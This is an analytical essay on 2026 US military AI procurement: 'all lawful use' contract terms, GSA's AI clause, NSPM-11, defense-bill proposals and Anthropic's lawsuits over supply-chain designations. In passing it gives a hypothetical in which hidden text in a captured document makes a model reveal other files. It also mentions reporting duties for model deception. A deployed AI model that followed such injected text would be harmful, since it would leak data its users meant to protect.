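### Whether better targeting spares civilians

Supporters of military AI reply that this objection ignores the civilians the technology saves. A system that processes more data than any analyst could might detect that a warehouse has become a clinic, or help choose a smaller weapon. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, accept that a properly constrained system could improve humanitarian outcomes, but think the reporting from Gaza suggests the opposite. They also note that a system like Lavender might pass a formal legal review of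 new weapons, because the danger lies mostly in how an army uses it. Maven began as a tool for analyzing video, and its operators later used it for targeting.

There is little evidence from American operations. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) studied the early use of Maven in Somalia and found no sign that it had reduced harm. US strikes and civilian deaths both rose after the military introduced it there. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* notes in its summary of the research that policy changes also contributed to the increase. The figures therefore don't show that Maven made strikes less accurate, but they are evidence against the claim that it has already made them safer.

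Both sides can cite Minab. Software that compared old target files with newer satellite images could have recognized the playground, and after the strike Palantir reportedly added a feature to Maven that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. The military could have asked for such a feature before the war. Whether AI spares civilians seems to depend on whether its buyers treat that as one of its purposes, and an "all lawful use" clause doesn't require them to.

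### A government that disregards its own law

The evidence for Allison-Hope and Levine's second step consists partly of rhetoric. Hegseth has dismissed "stupid rules of engagement". The Tech Justice Law Project recounts that in April Trump threatened to destroy every power plant and bridge in Iran and warned that "a whole civilization will die tonight". Carrying out such threats would almost certainly have involved war crimes, though threatening attacks is different from ordering them. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Hegseth has also said that "we never target civilians".

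The staffing cuts are better evidence because they affect what happens before a strike, regardless of what anyone says in public. The Pentagon had opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to reduce civilian harm, and ProPublica reports that this work ended as Hegseth made "lethality" a priority. According to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg report, the department cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90 percent and the Central Command team from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the attack.

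The law of war doesn't require a department to have such an office, and military lawyers still advise commanders. The Senate Armed Services Committee also voted to restrict Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the Minab investigation, according to Amnesty International USA. The second step of the argument therefore holds only in a limited form. The Pentagon has made it harder for its own officers to follow the law, but the public record doesn't establish that it has decided to break it.

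Even if it had, a stricter contract might not help. An unlawful strike already falls outside "all lawful use", and a usage policy is unlikely to stop a government willing to violate the Geneva Conventions. Anyone who accepts this argument should want vendors either to keep technical limits they control or not to sell AI for targeting.

### The effect on other governments

The third step is a prediction that vendors who accept the standard will find it harder to refuse other governments. Suppose an allied country's interior ministry wants to use a vendor's model to analyze journalists' private messages, which that country's law allows. A vendor with a human rights policy can refuse by citing a rule it applies to every customer, but one that has accepted "all lawful use" from the Pentagon has the awkward task of explaining to the ministry why it trusts American law and not that country's.

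A company that accepts the Pentagon's standard can still refuse to offer the same terms to anyone else, and companies already choose which countries they sell to. Allison-Hope and Levine's prediction is plausible, especially for allies who want the same product on the same terms, but they name no government that has cited the standard as a precedent so far.

Anthropic's limits would not have solved this problem, because they protect only Americans from mass surveillance, and the ministry could use that as an argument. OpenAI's and Google's terms also focused on domestic surveillance. Google's earlier surveillance pledge, which it has since dropped, was broader because it applied regardless of where the people under surveillance lived.

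## Rules extending the standard across the government

Hegseth's January memorandum covered only the Pentagon. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the government's central purchasing schedule, proposed a similar standard for civilian agencies, but it dropped most of the proposal after vendors objected. In June, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI for the military, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. NSPM-11 addresses a vendor's technical ability to interfere with a model it has already sold, which the January memorandum had left unclear, but does not use the phrase "all lawful use".

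### The Pentagon's unpublished clause

Hegseth set a July 8 deadline for putting standard "any lawful use" language into the Pentagon's AI contracts. Five months after that deadline, the Pentagon does not appear to have published the language. Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) noted in February that it was "not yet publicly released". Hegseth did not order officials to publish it, so the Pentagon may be using a standard text that outsiders haven't seen.

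The Pentagon has issued contract language on the January memorandum's other theme, ideological neutrality. On October 20 John Tenaglia, who heads its contracting policy, sent buyers templates for deciding what a vendor must disclose, soliciting bids and writing the final contract. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that Tenaglia called compliance with the White House's directives on "unbiased AI" mandatory but let each part of the department adapt the wording to its purchase. Harper does not mention lawful use or usage policies.

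Until a standard text appears, each vendor's terms are whatever it negotiated. A company considering selling to the Pentagon has no official wording it can check to learn whether "lawful" refers to the law at signing, or what it could do if it disagreed with the Pentagon's lawyers.

### GSA's March draft

GSA released a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6, a week after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. It would have given the government an irrevocable, royalty-free license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. A vendor presumably could not have withdrawn its permission during that time, even if it thought an agency was misusing the model. The clause would also have overridden any conflicting terms in the vendor's usage policy.

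The draft said the system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or analyses because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but it did not require vendors to retrain the model or alter its weights. These provisions are hard to reconcile because a refusal learned in training may come from a discretionary policy but is part of the weights. A filter that enforces a usage policy clearly applies a discretionary policy, and the vendor can switch it off. Vendors would probably have had to remove their filters but could have left the model unchanged.

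GSA didn't specify who would decide whether a purpose was lawful, so in practice agencies would have decided. It also didn't tie the license to the law as it stood on a particular date. The most natural reading of a license for "any lawful" purpose that lasts for the whole contract is that the permitted uses change when the law does.

The only exception was that an agency and a contractor could agree to revise the license for a particular order, so a company whose model an agency badly wanted might have kept some of its restrictions.

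Most of the draft's other duties protected the government as a customer:

- The government would own its data and any custom version of the model, and vendors could not train other models on that data.
- Vendors could use only American AI systems, with no foreign components.
- They had to report security incidents within 72 hours.
- Before withdrawing a model, they had to make reasonable efforts to let agencies try its successor alongside it, for 30 days if it was a major version.
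- Agencies could test models for bias, truthfulness and safety whenever they liked.

Tillipman had warned that agencies buying AI in a hurry often go without protections like these. But one of them would have barred a vendor's staff from looking at government data unless strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident. Staff could not have routinely read suspicious prompts, which would have made misuse harder to detect.

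### How the clause changed

GSA had planned to add the clause to its purchasing schedule in the spring but postponed it when companies asked for more time to comment, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*. One problem for companies was that the one signing the contract often doesn't make the model. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The firm would have to certify that its AI supplier complied with every provision, even though it had bought access to the model by clicking "accept" on terms it couldn't negotiate.

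GSA published a much narrower draft on June 17. The license now covered only the purposes and scope of work in each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA also dropped the rule against refusals, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). It replaced the ban on foreign AI with a duty to use American models as much as possible.

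Suppose Veterans Affairs buys a model to summarize medical records, and a manager later wants to use it to search employees' emails for leaks to the press. If the search is legal, the March license would have allowed it even if the vendor's usage policy prohibited it. Under the June draft's narrower license, the agency would need a contract that covers the new use, and the vendor could refuse to sign one.

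By August, the comments were mostly about other things. The PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower license and asked for a phased timetable and changes to duties that developers of open-weight models could not carry out. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the neutrality principles and to rules that might exclude open-source AI.

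GSA issued the final clause in late September as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that it can apply before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on October 19. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, also by Wiley, reported that GSA planned to add it to the purchasing schedule on November 6. In late November, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) still described the clause as a deviation, with formal rulemaking to follow.

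The final clause still overrides conflicting vendor terms, but it probably still limits the license to the work in the contract, which would make conflicts with a vendor's usage policy much less common. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) lists the changes since June and does not mention the return of either the broad license or the rule against refusals. Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually. The government can suspend its use of a model at any time.

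GSA also adopted an idea similar to one from Tillipman, who had spoken at its July listening session. The clause defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works. A vendor's log of the subjects an agency keeps asking about could well qualify, which might further limit how the vendor can use its own monitoring.

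"All lawful use" has not become the general standard for civilian agencies. Under the final clause, their vendors must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's guardrails.

### What NSPM-11 requires of vendors

NSPM-11 tells national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary has the capability to prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions, to disable or degrade it, or to "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". Agencies are to do this "through contractual clauses or other means".

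The memorandum binds agencies, not companies, so a vendor with an existing contract does not have to give anything up until it agrees to an amendment, though an agency may threaten to take its business elsewhere. "Other means" could include running the government's own copy of the model's weights on government computers. Models with downloadable weights already meet most of the requirement.

Hegseth's order on contract language addressed vendors' contractual restrictions on use, while NSPM-11 addresses their capability to disable the software. A vendor could remove the restrictions from its contract and still keep that capability. If a vendor breaks a promise to allow any lawful use, the government has a claim against it, but that is little help to a unit whose software has just stopped working. The administration therefore also wants vendors to lack the means to disable it.

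The new rule seems a greater threat to OpenAI's arrangement than to the Anthropic arrangement the Pentagon rejected. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but says it controls a safety stack that can block requests. Anthropic's two limits were contractual, and it had no technical control over Claude on the Pentagon's systems, so an arrangement like that would satisfy much of the rule.

A vendor might also prevent use by ending its contract. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* interprets the rule as barring a company from unilaterally withdrawing a deployed model. If agencies write that restriction into contracts, a vendor that believes the government has broken the terms will lose the strongest remedy it might have negotiated.

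Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They can terminate for default, meaning the company failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. This requirement also covers contracts on which such a company is only a subcontractor. A firm like Palantir could therefore lose work because of whose model it uses, which gives it a strong reason to drop that supplier before this happens.

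The memorandum does not say how many incidents make a pattern, or whether declining to sign a clause counts as conduct. The agencies that run the contracts will decide both. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year, for example to keep a mission-critical application running, test a system or share intelligence about threats. The agency must report the waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not require the agency to tell Congress, and it does not say whether a waiver can be renewed.

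NSPM-11 also prohibits agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". This adds little protection against bulk analysis of purchased data, because the law already permits so much of it. "Unauthorized" could cover a search that no statute forbids but that nobody approved, although officials within the same agencies would often give the approval. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. The memorandum expressly creates no legal rights, so nobody can sue to enforce it.

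### A model trained to refuse a lawful request

Suppose an Air Force officer gives a model a list of enemy radars and asks which ones to destroy first. The request is lawful, but the model refuses because the vendor trained it not to help plan attacks. Whether the vendor has "prevented use" of the system depends on how one reads the memorandum.

On a narrow reading, "capability" means power over a system already in use, such as a remote shutdown or a filter the vendor can tighten overnight. The refusal doesn't count as one, because it is a property of the product that the Air Force could have discovered by testing it before buying. The officer can still use the system for everything else, and the vendor is not doing anything to it.

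A broad reading starts from the mission. The officer needed a list of priorities and didn't get one, so the vendor's training decision prevented the use that mattered. The requirement that AI be "steerable" somewhat supports this reading. The White House defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior to pursue a given set of objectives, and the Air Force would expect to set those objectives. But the definition doesn't specify who does the shaping, so the Air Force could meet it by retraining its own copy of the model.

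Another reading would let a vendor build in refusals that the government knows about and has approved. This reading is grammatically awkward because the phrase about approval comes right after "materially modify" and may apply only to modifications. If so, a vendor could not keep the power to prevent use even with permission. However, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) applies "without prior approval" to disabling, degrading and modifying alike. It also omits "prevent use of", the words that best fit a refusal, which suggests that trained refusals were not the main concern.

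| Reading | Trained refusal | Filter the vendor controls | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: only power over a deployed system counts | Allowed | Not allowed if the vendor can use it to block work | Material changes need approval |
| Broad: refusing any lawful request counts | Not allowed | Not allowed if it blocks lawful requests | Material changes need approval; the agency may demand one that removes refusals |
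| Consent: only unapproved interference counts | Allowed if the agency approved it | Allowed at agreed settings | A material change that adds refusals needs approval |

The narrow reading fits the word "capability" best, and the consent reading would be the easiest to apply. But whichever reading is correct, an agency that wants fewer refusals can ask for them in the contract, as the Pentagon did when it proposed "minimal refusal rates" to OpenAI. The March GSA draft was clearer than NSPM-11 on this point because it would have exempted vendors from retraining their models, and NSPM-11 has no such exception.

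The broad reading would also make the termination rule much harsher. If every refusal of a lawful request were a violation, a cautious model could refuse enough requests in an afternoon to establish a "pattern of conduct," even if no one at the company had done anything.

### Failure in combat, repairs and misuse

The administration's reason is that military tools have to work in a war. According to the memorandum, personnel need "full confidence that those tools will be available when they matter most", and nobody should be able to sever the supply chain during a conflict. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes Emil Michael drawing a related lesson from the fight with Anthropic, that the government can't put "the rules and the policies of the United States military" in one company's hands.

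This is a good argument against a hidden shutdown switch, which an enemy might also find, and it applies to well-meant changes too. An officer who has tested a model needs to know that it will behave the same way later, and a vendor that updates it without notice after the test can cause a failure.

But the rule removes only part of the government's dependence on its vendors, because a company that can't switch off its model can still stop improving it. Toh and Mullins trace this dependence to decades of privatizing military technology.

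Vendors also have good reasons to intervene. A company might discover that hidden text in a captured document can make its model reveal the contents of other files, and have a fix ready within an hour. If the fix counts as a material modification, the company has to wait for approval. The memorandum doesn't define "materially", sets no deadline for the government to respond and makes no exception for emergencies.

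Contracts could solve most of this. An agency could approve security fixes in advance and require testing of any update that changes how the model answers. GSA's clause is a starting point. Zava recommends it to private buyers because it combines notice of model changes, access to the successor model, and tests that the customer runs.

Misuse is harder to deal with because the agency itself may be responsible. If a spy steals an analyst's password, the agency and the vendor both want the account closed, and the agency should approve that within minutes. If the agency is using the model to score Americans' loyalty, the vendor would need that same agency's permission to stop it. NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads responsible for preventing unlawful surveillance and gives the vendor no role. If the vendor found out, it could complain to an inspector general or go to court, but the model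 would keep running in the meantime.

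## What Congress has proposed

An "all lawful use" contract permits whatever the law permits, so Congress could narrow every such contract at once by passing a statute. If it barred the Pentagon from using AI to score Americans' loyalty, xAI's and OpenAI's agreements would both stop permitting that use, without renegotiation. The statute would also cover models with downloadable weights, and Hegseth could not rewrite it as he can Directive 3000.09.

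Congress does not appear to have passed such a law by early December 2026. The most likely place for one is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2027, the annual bill that sets defense policy and authorizes most military spending. *The NDAA*, a commentary for the research group LawAI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), counts it among the few "must-pass" bills. That status attracts lawmakers whose proposals would probably stall on their own.

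### The Senate committee's text

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the bill, S. 4784, on June 10, five days after Trump signed NSPM-11. Its section on autonomous weapons and military AI builds on the directive's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is undefined. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee tried to make the phrase more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it, and take manual control if it fails. The system would have to show them enough data to do this and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

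If the rule on records covers targeting software like Maven as well as weapons, it could help after a strike like the one on the school in Minab, where outsiders still can't tell what AI contributed. The committee would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

Systems would have to comply with international law, the law of armed conflict, treaties, rules of engagement and Pentagon policy. This requirement partly answers the complaint that "lawful" means only what American law allows, although the Pentagon would still interpret the international rules first.

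The committee would write the directive's review process into law and add criteria for testing. This could prevent Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board from waiving the process, because the board can waive only requirements that aren't statutory. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the committee's text doesn't address the directive's own waiver for urgent military need, so it is unclear whether that waiver would survive.

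The only categorical ban would stop AI from making any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but AI could still help choose nuclear targets.

All of this falls short of Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons. A drone could still find and attack vehicles without human approval, as long as an operator could monitor and stop it. The committee largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would establish a United States Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command.

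The text might still strengthen OpenAI's position. OpenAI's weapons clause depends on a rule that requires human control, and a statute requiring a means of manual control would be closer to such a rule than the directive is.

Most of the language comes from a bill that Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on June 8. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) described it as a framework for how the Pentagon acquires and tests AI, among other things. The committee's Republican majority accepted it into the base text within two days, along with substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

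The Arms Control Association finds the committee text's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals. A general instruction to respect privacy law would not cover purchased data, so Anthropic's surveillance limit would still have no equivalent in statute.

### The House draft and three rival bills

The House committee's draft leaves more to the Pentagon. It would require the department to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including the directive, within a year. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the new policy would have to "preserve existing human command responsibility for the use of force" and include procedures for identifying who authorizes, supervises and ends an attack. The Pentagon would write the policy and could revise it later. The draft doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and Basumallik and colleagues mention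 no limit on domestic surveillance in their comparison.

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March, soon after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. In June she told NOTUS that she expected it to go into the Senate's base text. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reported that the emerging text might ban using AI to spy on Americans, to launch nuclear weapons, or to kill without human authorization. The ban on unauthorized killing would come close to Anthropic's weapons limit. The text the committee approved about a week later kept the nuclear ban, but on weapons it calls for judgment and supervision, a looser standard than authorization.

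Adam Schiff of California introduced the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act on June 8. According to a UPI report in the Miami Herald, it would set guardrails for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and for surveillance systems that use AI. It therefore covers both of the subjects Anthropic raised. Gizmodo called it very similar to Slotkin's bill and to one from Kirsten Gillibrand of New York.

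Kelly and Subramanyam focus on weapons. In *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly), Subramanyam says their bill ensures that an operator "can always oversee, override, or shut down an autonomous weapon". A weapon that an operator can shut down can still be autonomous, so the bill would regulate a use that Anthropic wanted to exclude. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the provision Kelly added to the defense bill would codify the directive.

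### Gillibrand's bill, S. 4656

Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which she introduced on June 2, would set much stricter limits. It would write versions of both of Anthropic's limits into law, with exceptions.

It would also require every Pentagon contract for a frontier model to include a clause obliging the supplier to report security incidents and worrying behavior by its models. Its definition of a contract includes any "other agreement", which seems broad enough to cover the other transaction agreements the Pentagon signed in 2025. Existing contracts would need the clause within 90 days of enactment.

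A vendor would have 72 hours to report stolen model weights, foreign attempts to steal its secrets, or tampering with training data or safety filters. It would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and any "materially concerning model behavior" it hadn't disclosed before, such as deception or a much greater ability to hack. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees. These duties cover problems with the model itself, so a vendor that discovered the Pentagon misusing a working model would gain no new right to object. The bill also doesn't forbid "all lawful use" clauses or restore vendors' usage policies.

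On surveillance, the Pentagon could not use AI on information about Americans in the United States in order to:

- work out who they are by linking datasets
- track them or map their routines and associations
- give them risk scores or make other predictions about them
- build watchlists or dossiers on them
- single them out for investigation, unless federal law expressly authorizes it and there is a documented reason

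There are exceptions for cyber defense, for people who consent, and for counterintelligence or protecting troops against a "specific, credible, and articulable threat".

Gillibrand's bill would not stop the Defense Intelligence Agency from buying the records of 50 million phone owners, but it would ban using AI to match the phones to names, and it would also ban scoring the owners for loyalty. The agency couldn't justify this as a search for spies, because a search through 50 million people doesn't begin with a specific threat. The ban applies whether the agency bought the data or intercepted it, and it goes further than Anthropic's limit because it protects a single person as well as a population.

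However, the ban applies only to the Pentagon, so it wouldn't stop the FBI or immigration authorities. It also doesn't cover Americans abroad. The section creates no new right to sue, which leaves Pentagon lawyers to interpret the exceptions unless a case reaches court some other way.

Gillibrand's bill would prohibit the Pentagon from developing, buying or using autonomous weapons, which it defines much as the directive does. Its exceptions resemble the directive's list of weapons that can skip senior review, but the bill would ban any autonomous weapon outside them. Semi-autonomous weapons qualify for an exception only if they have no autonomous mode. Anduril's Altius drone probably wouldn't qualify, although the directive lets the military operate it as a semi-autonomous weapon.

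Missile defense would be legal if it protected a staffed base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft and an operator could intervene. The commander facing a hundred incoming missiles could let Claude assign and fire the interceptors only if the secretary had certified that system to Congress at least 30 days before fielding it. Connecting Claude to the interceptors during the attack would be illegal.

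The Pentagon would have to ask Congress to approve any other autonomous weapon. In its request, it would explain why a weapon whose targets are chosen by a person couldn't do the job, and include the general counsel's opinion on distinction and proportionality. To approve the request, Congress would have to pass a joint resolution naming the weapon and its mission. The approval would expire after three years.

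AI that recommends targets to an officer would remain legal, but an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve it before deployment. The officer would need training in how the system fails and, where technically feasible, access to the basis for its recommendations. These requirements partly address Batt's objection that Anthropic's limits ignored such systems, but they set no minimum time for reviewing a target.

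| Measure | Mass surveillance of Americans | Fully autonomous weapons | Statute or policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee text (S. 4784) | Some protection, less specific than rival bills | Allowed with supervision, records and testing | Statutory minimum, built on the undefined "appropriate" judgment |
| House committee draft (H.R. 8800) | No limit reported | Allowed | Statute tells the Pentagon to write policy |
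| Coons-Reed | Close to the Senate committee text | Close to the Senate committee text | Statute |
| Kelly-Subramanyam | No limit reported | Allowed if an operator can override them | Statute |
| Slotkin | Ban on using AI to spy on Americans | Ban on killing without human authorization | Statute |
| Schiff | Guardrails on AI surveillance | Guardrails on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Statute |
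| Gillibrand (S. 4656) | Most AI analysis of individuals banned | Banned, apart from listed exceptions and weapons Congress approves | Statute |

A bipartisan Senate bill from October would have the defense secretary create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon would learn more about its vendors, but Vincent describes no limit on what the Pentagon does with their models.

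### Would statutory limits slow the military down?

Supporters of the bills mostly deny that they are asking the military to choose between speed and safety. Gillibrand said in The Debrief that the aim was "not to stifle technological progress" but to set clear rules that keep humans in charge. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026) acknowledges that China and Russia are adopting military AI at an accelerating pace and that falling behind could cost the United States a decisive advantage, but adds that "speed must be matched with care". Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told Small Wars Journal that the United States could be legally and ethically exposed if an autonomous weapon killed civilians and nobody had clearly made the decision.

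The opposing worry is that Congress will write rules for today's technology and then fail to update them. A statute is also the hardest kind of barrier to remove, and NSPM-11 requires the Pentagon to remove barriers. Congress's record gives this worry some support. In last year's defense bill, it ordered a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, but the framework isn't due until June 2027, and the assessments of major systems aren't due until January 2028. That schedule is far too slow for Hegseth's 30-day target.

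Gillibrand's weapons ban would cause the clearest delay. Even with her bill's expedited procedures, approval could take weeks, and either chamber could vote no. That might be a serious handicap in a war against an enemy that had begun using autonomous drones. The Senate committee's text carries much less of this risk because most of what it requires is already Pentagon policy or close to it. Basumallik and colleagues suggest letting the Pentagon depart from some rules when necessary, and having a prescriptive law expire after a year or two so that Congress has to revisit it.

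An expiry date makes more sense for weapons than for surveillance, because surveillance gets easier as models improve. The argument from speed is also weaker for surveillance, especially if the law has exceptions for cyber defense and specific threats.

Other critics think the bills are too permissive. Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of* quotes arms control experts who welcomed Gillibrand's and Slotkin's bills but warned that workarounds could weaken them. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) also see important gaps in the protection of civilians.

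### The defense bill in December 2026

The House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that most Democrats opposed it because of the war in Iran, and that Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version a week earlier for the same reason. House Republicans also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a contested voter identification bill, to the House bill.

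The Senate's vote to take up its bill failed 50 to 46. By September 18, according to the watchdog group POGO, the two chambers were about to start negotiating a common text, and the Senate might rely on its committee's draft without debating it. Gillibrand and Slotkin had reportedly planned to offer their bills as amendments. By blocking debate on the bill because of Iran, Democrats may have denied their own colleagues the chance to strengthen the AI provisions on the floor.

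In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging negotiators to include strong limits. Ioanes (2026), in *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*, reported that some Democrats were trying on November 12 to remove measures on weapons technology cooperation with Israel. The two chambers do not appear to have published a compromise text by early December, so the AI provisions could still be kept or dropped. The committee drafts are a poor guide to the final bill because late changes are common. Last year, for example, negotiators dropped a proposal to override state AI laws shortly before the bill passed.

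The separate bills have even less time, because any that haven't passed when the new Congress convenes in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

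## What the courts decided

Anthropic's two lawsuits concerned what the government may do to a company that refuses its terms, and they ended in opposite rulings. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the Pentagon's two supply-chain-risk designations of Anthropic. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) upheld the other.

Neither court decided whether the Pentagon may demand "all lawful use", because Anthropic had not challenged the demand. Anthropic also did not claim a right to keep the Pentagon as a customer, and Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Both courts had to decide whether the Pentagon could designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Lin also had to rule on President Trump's order that every agency stop using Claude, and on a ban Hegseth had announced for defense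 contractors.

### The orders of February 27

Trump gave his order in a social media post, writing that the government would never do business with Anthropic again and threatening "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during the six-month phase-out. According to the ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, agencies began to comply within hours. The government's personnel office blocked Claude, and the State Department gave an instruction to "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). The agency that looks after nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders a few days later.

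In his post that afternoon, Hegseth designated Anthropic and also ordered that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the order would have stopped a cloud company with an Army contract from renting servers to Anthropic or buying Claude to write its own advertisements.

### Two statutes and two lawsuits

The Pentagon made two formal designations on March 3, under different laws, and notified Anthropic of both the next day in almost identical words.

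One law is section 3252 of Title 10, which Congress passed in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers could plant malicious code in military systems. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons. The secretary may do this only to reduce the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. The secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain this to Congress. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.

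The other law is section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers purchases of information technology more broadly, and the risk can come from "any person". An agency must normally give the company notice and 30 days to respond, but it can act first if national security urgently requires it. The Pentagon took this faster route. According to the petition from Anthropic (2026), the notice covered all the company's products within the law's reach, took effect immediately and would last until Hegseth ended it in writing. It also kept Anthropic out of subcontracts.

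Neither designation could exclude Anthropic from civilian agencies. As Lawfare explained, a government-wide ban under the 2018 law would have needed matching orders from the secretary of homeland security and the director of national intelligence, after an interagency process and 30 days' notice to Anthropic. None of this appears to have happened, so Trump's order had no apparent basis in statute.

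Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. It needed both because challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, while challenges to the section 3252 designation and the two social media orders belong in a district court.

### Lin's findings on retaliation

Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that blocked the section 3252 designation and both orders while the case continued. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from moving to other vendors. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* contrasted her use of the word "Orwellian" with the D.C. Circuit's milder tone. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

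In August, Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, finding no dispute over the important facts that would require a trial. By then the government had handed over the record behind the designation. The reasons given were all in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, dated one business day after Hegseth announced the designation.

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people for protected speech. The government's lawyers argued that the case involved only a contract negotiation, not speech. Lin answered that the proper limits on the government's use of AI are a matter of public concern, even when the speaker is also negotiating a contract. She found direct evidence of motive in officials' statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press"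 among the reasons it had become a greater risk.

The government could still have won by showing that it would have taken the same action against a company that refused without speaking publicly. Lin thought it had not. Anthropic's two limits had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk. Nobody raised a supply-chain designation until the dispute was in the news.

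This may be the part of her ruling most open to attack on appeal. Hegseth's ultimatum of February 24 had already tied the designation to the contract terms, so a company that refused quietly might also have been designated. Lin concluded that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by accepting the terms. She relied partly on a later court filing, in which the government said it would worry about Anthropic tampering with Claude whatever the contract allowed. But the filing is better evidence of what the government's lawyers found useful to argue months later than of what Hegseth would have done in February.

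Even so, procurement concerns don't easily explain the insults or the decision to announce a punishment before anyone had done the paperwork. Lin's reading of section 3252 also doesn't depend on why Hegseth acted.

### Lin on access and "trust"

Michael's main fear in the memorandum was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. The government offered nothing to contradict Anthropic's evidence that it has no access to deployed models. Michael repeated the fear in a sworn declaration on March 17 but left it out of his next one, a week later. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that live access was "not DoW's true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude before delivering it.

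Lin pointed out that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to deploy it. Many software vendors could try to hide something in an update, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" AI model. Anthropic differed only in that the Pentagon said it no longer trusted the company.

She held that distrust was not enough to justify the designation. Section 3252 is about covert sabotage, but Anthropic had stated its conditions openly and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. A vendor does not become an adversary because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". Otherwise, a secretary could designate any supplier he found difficult.

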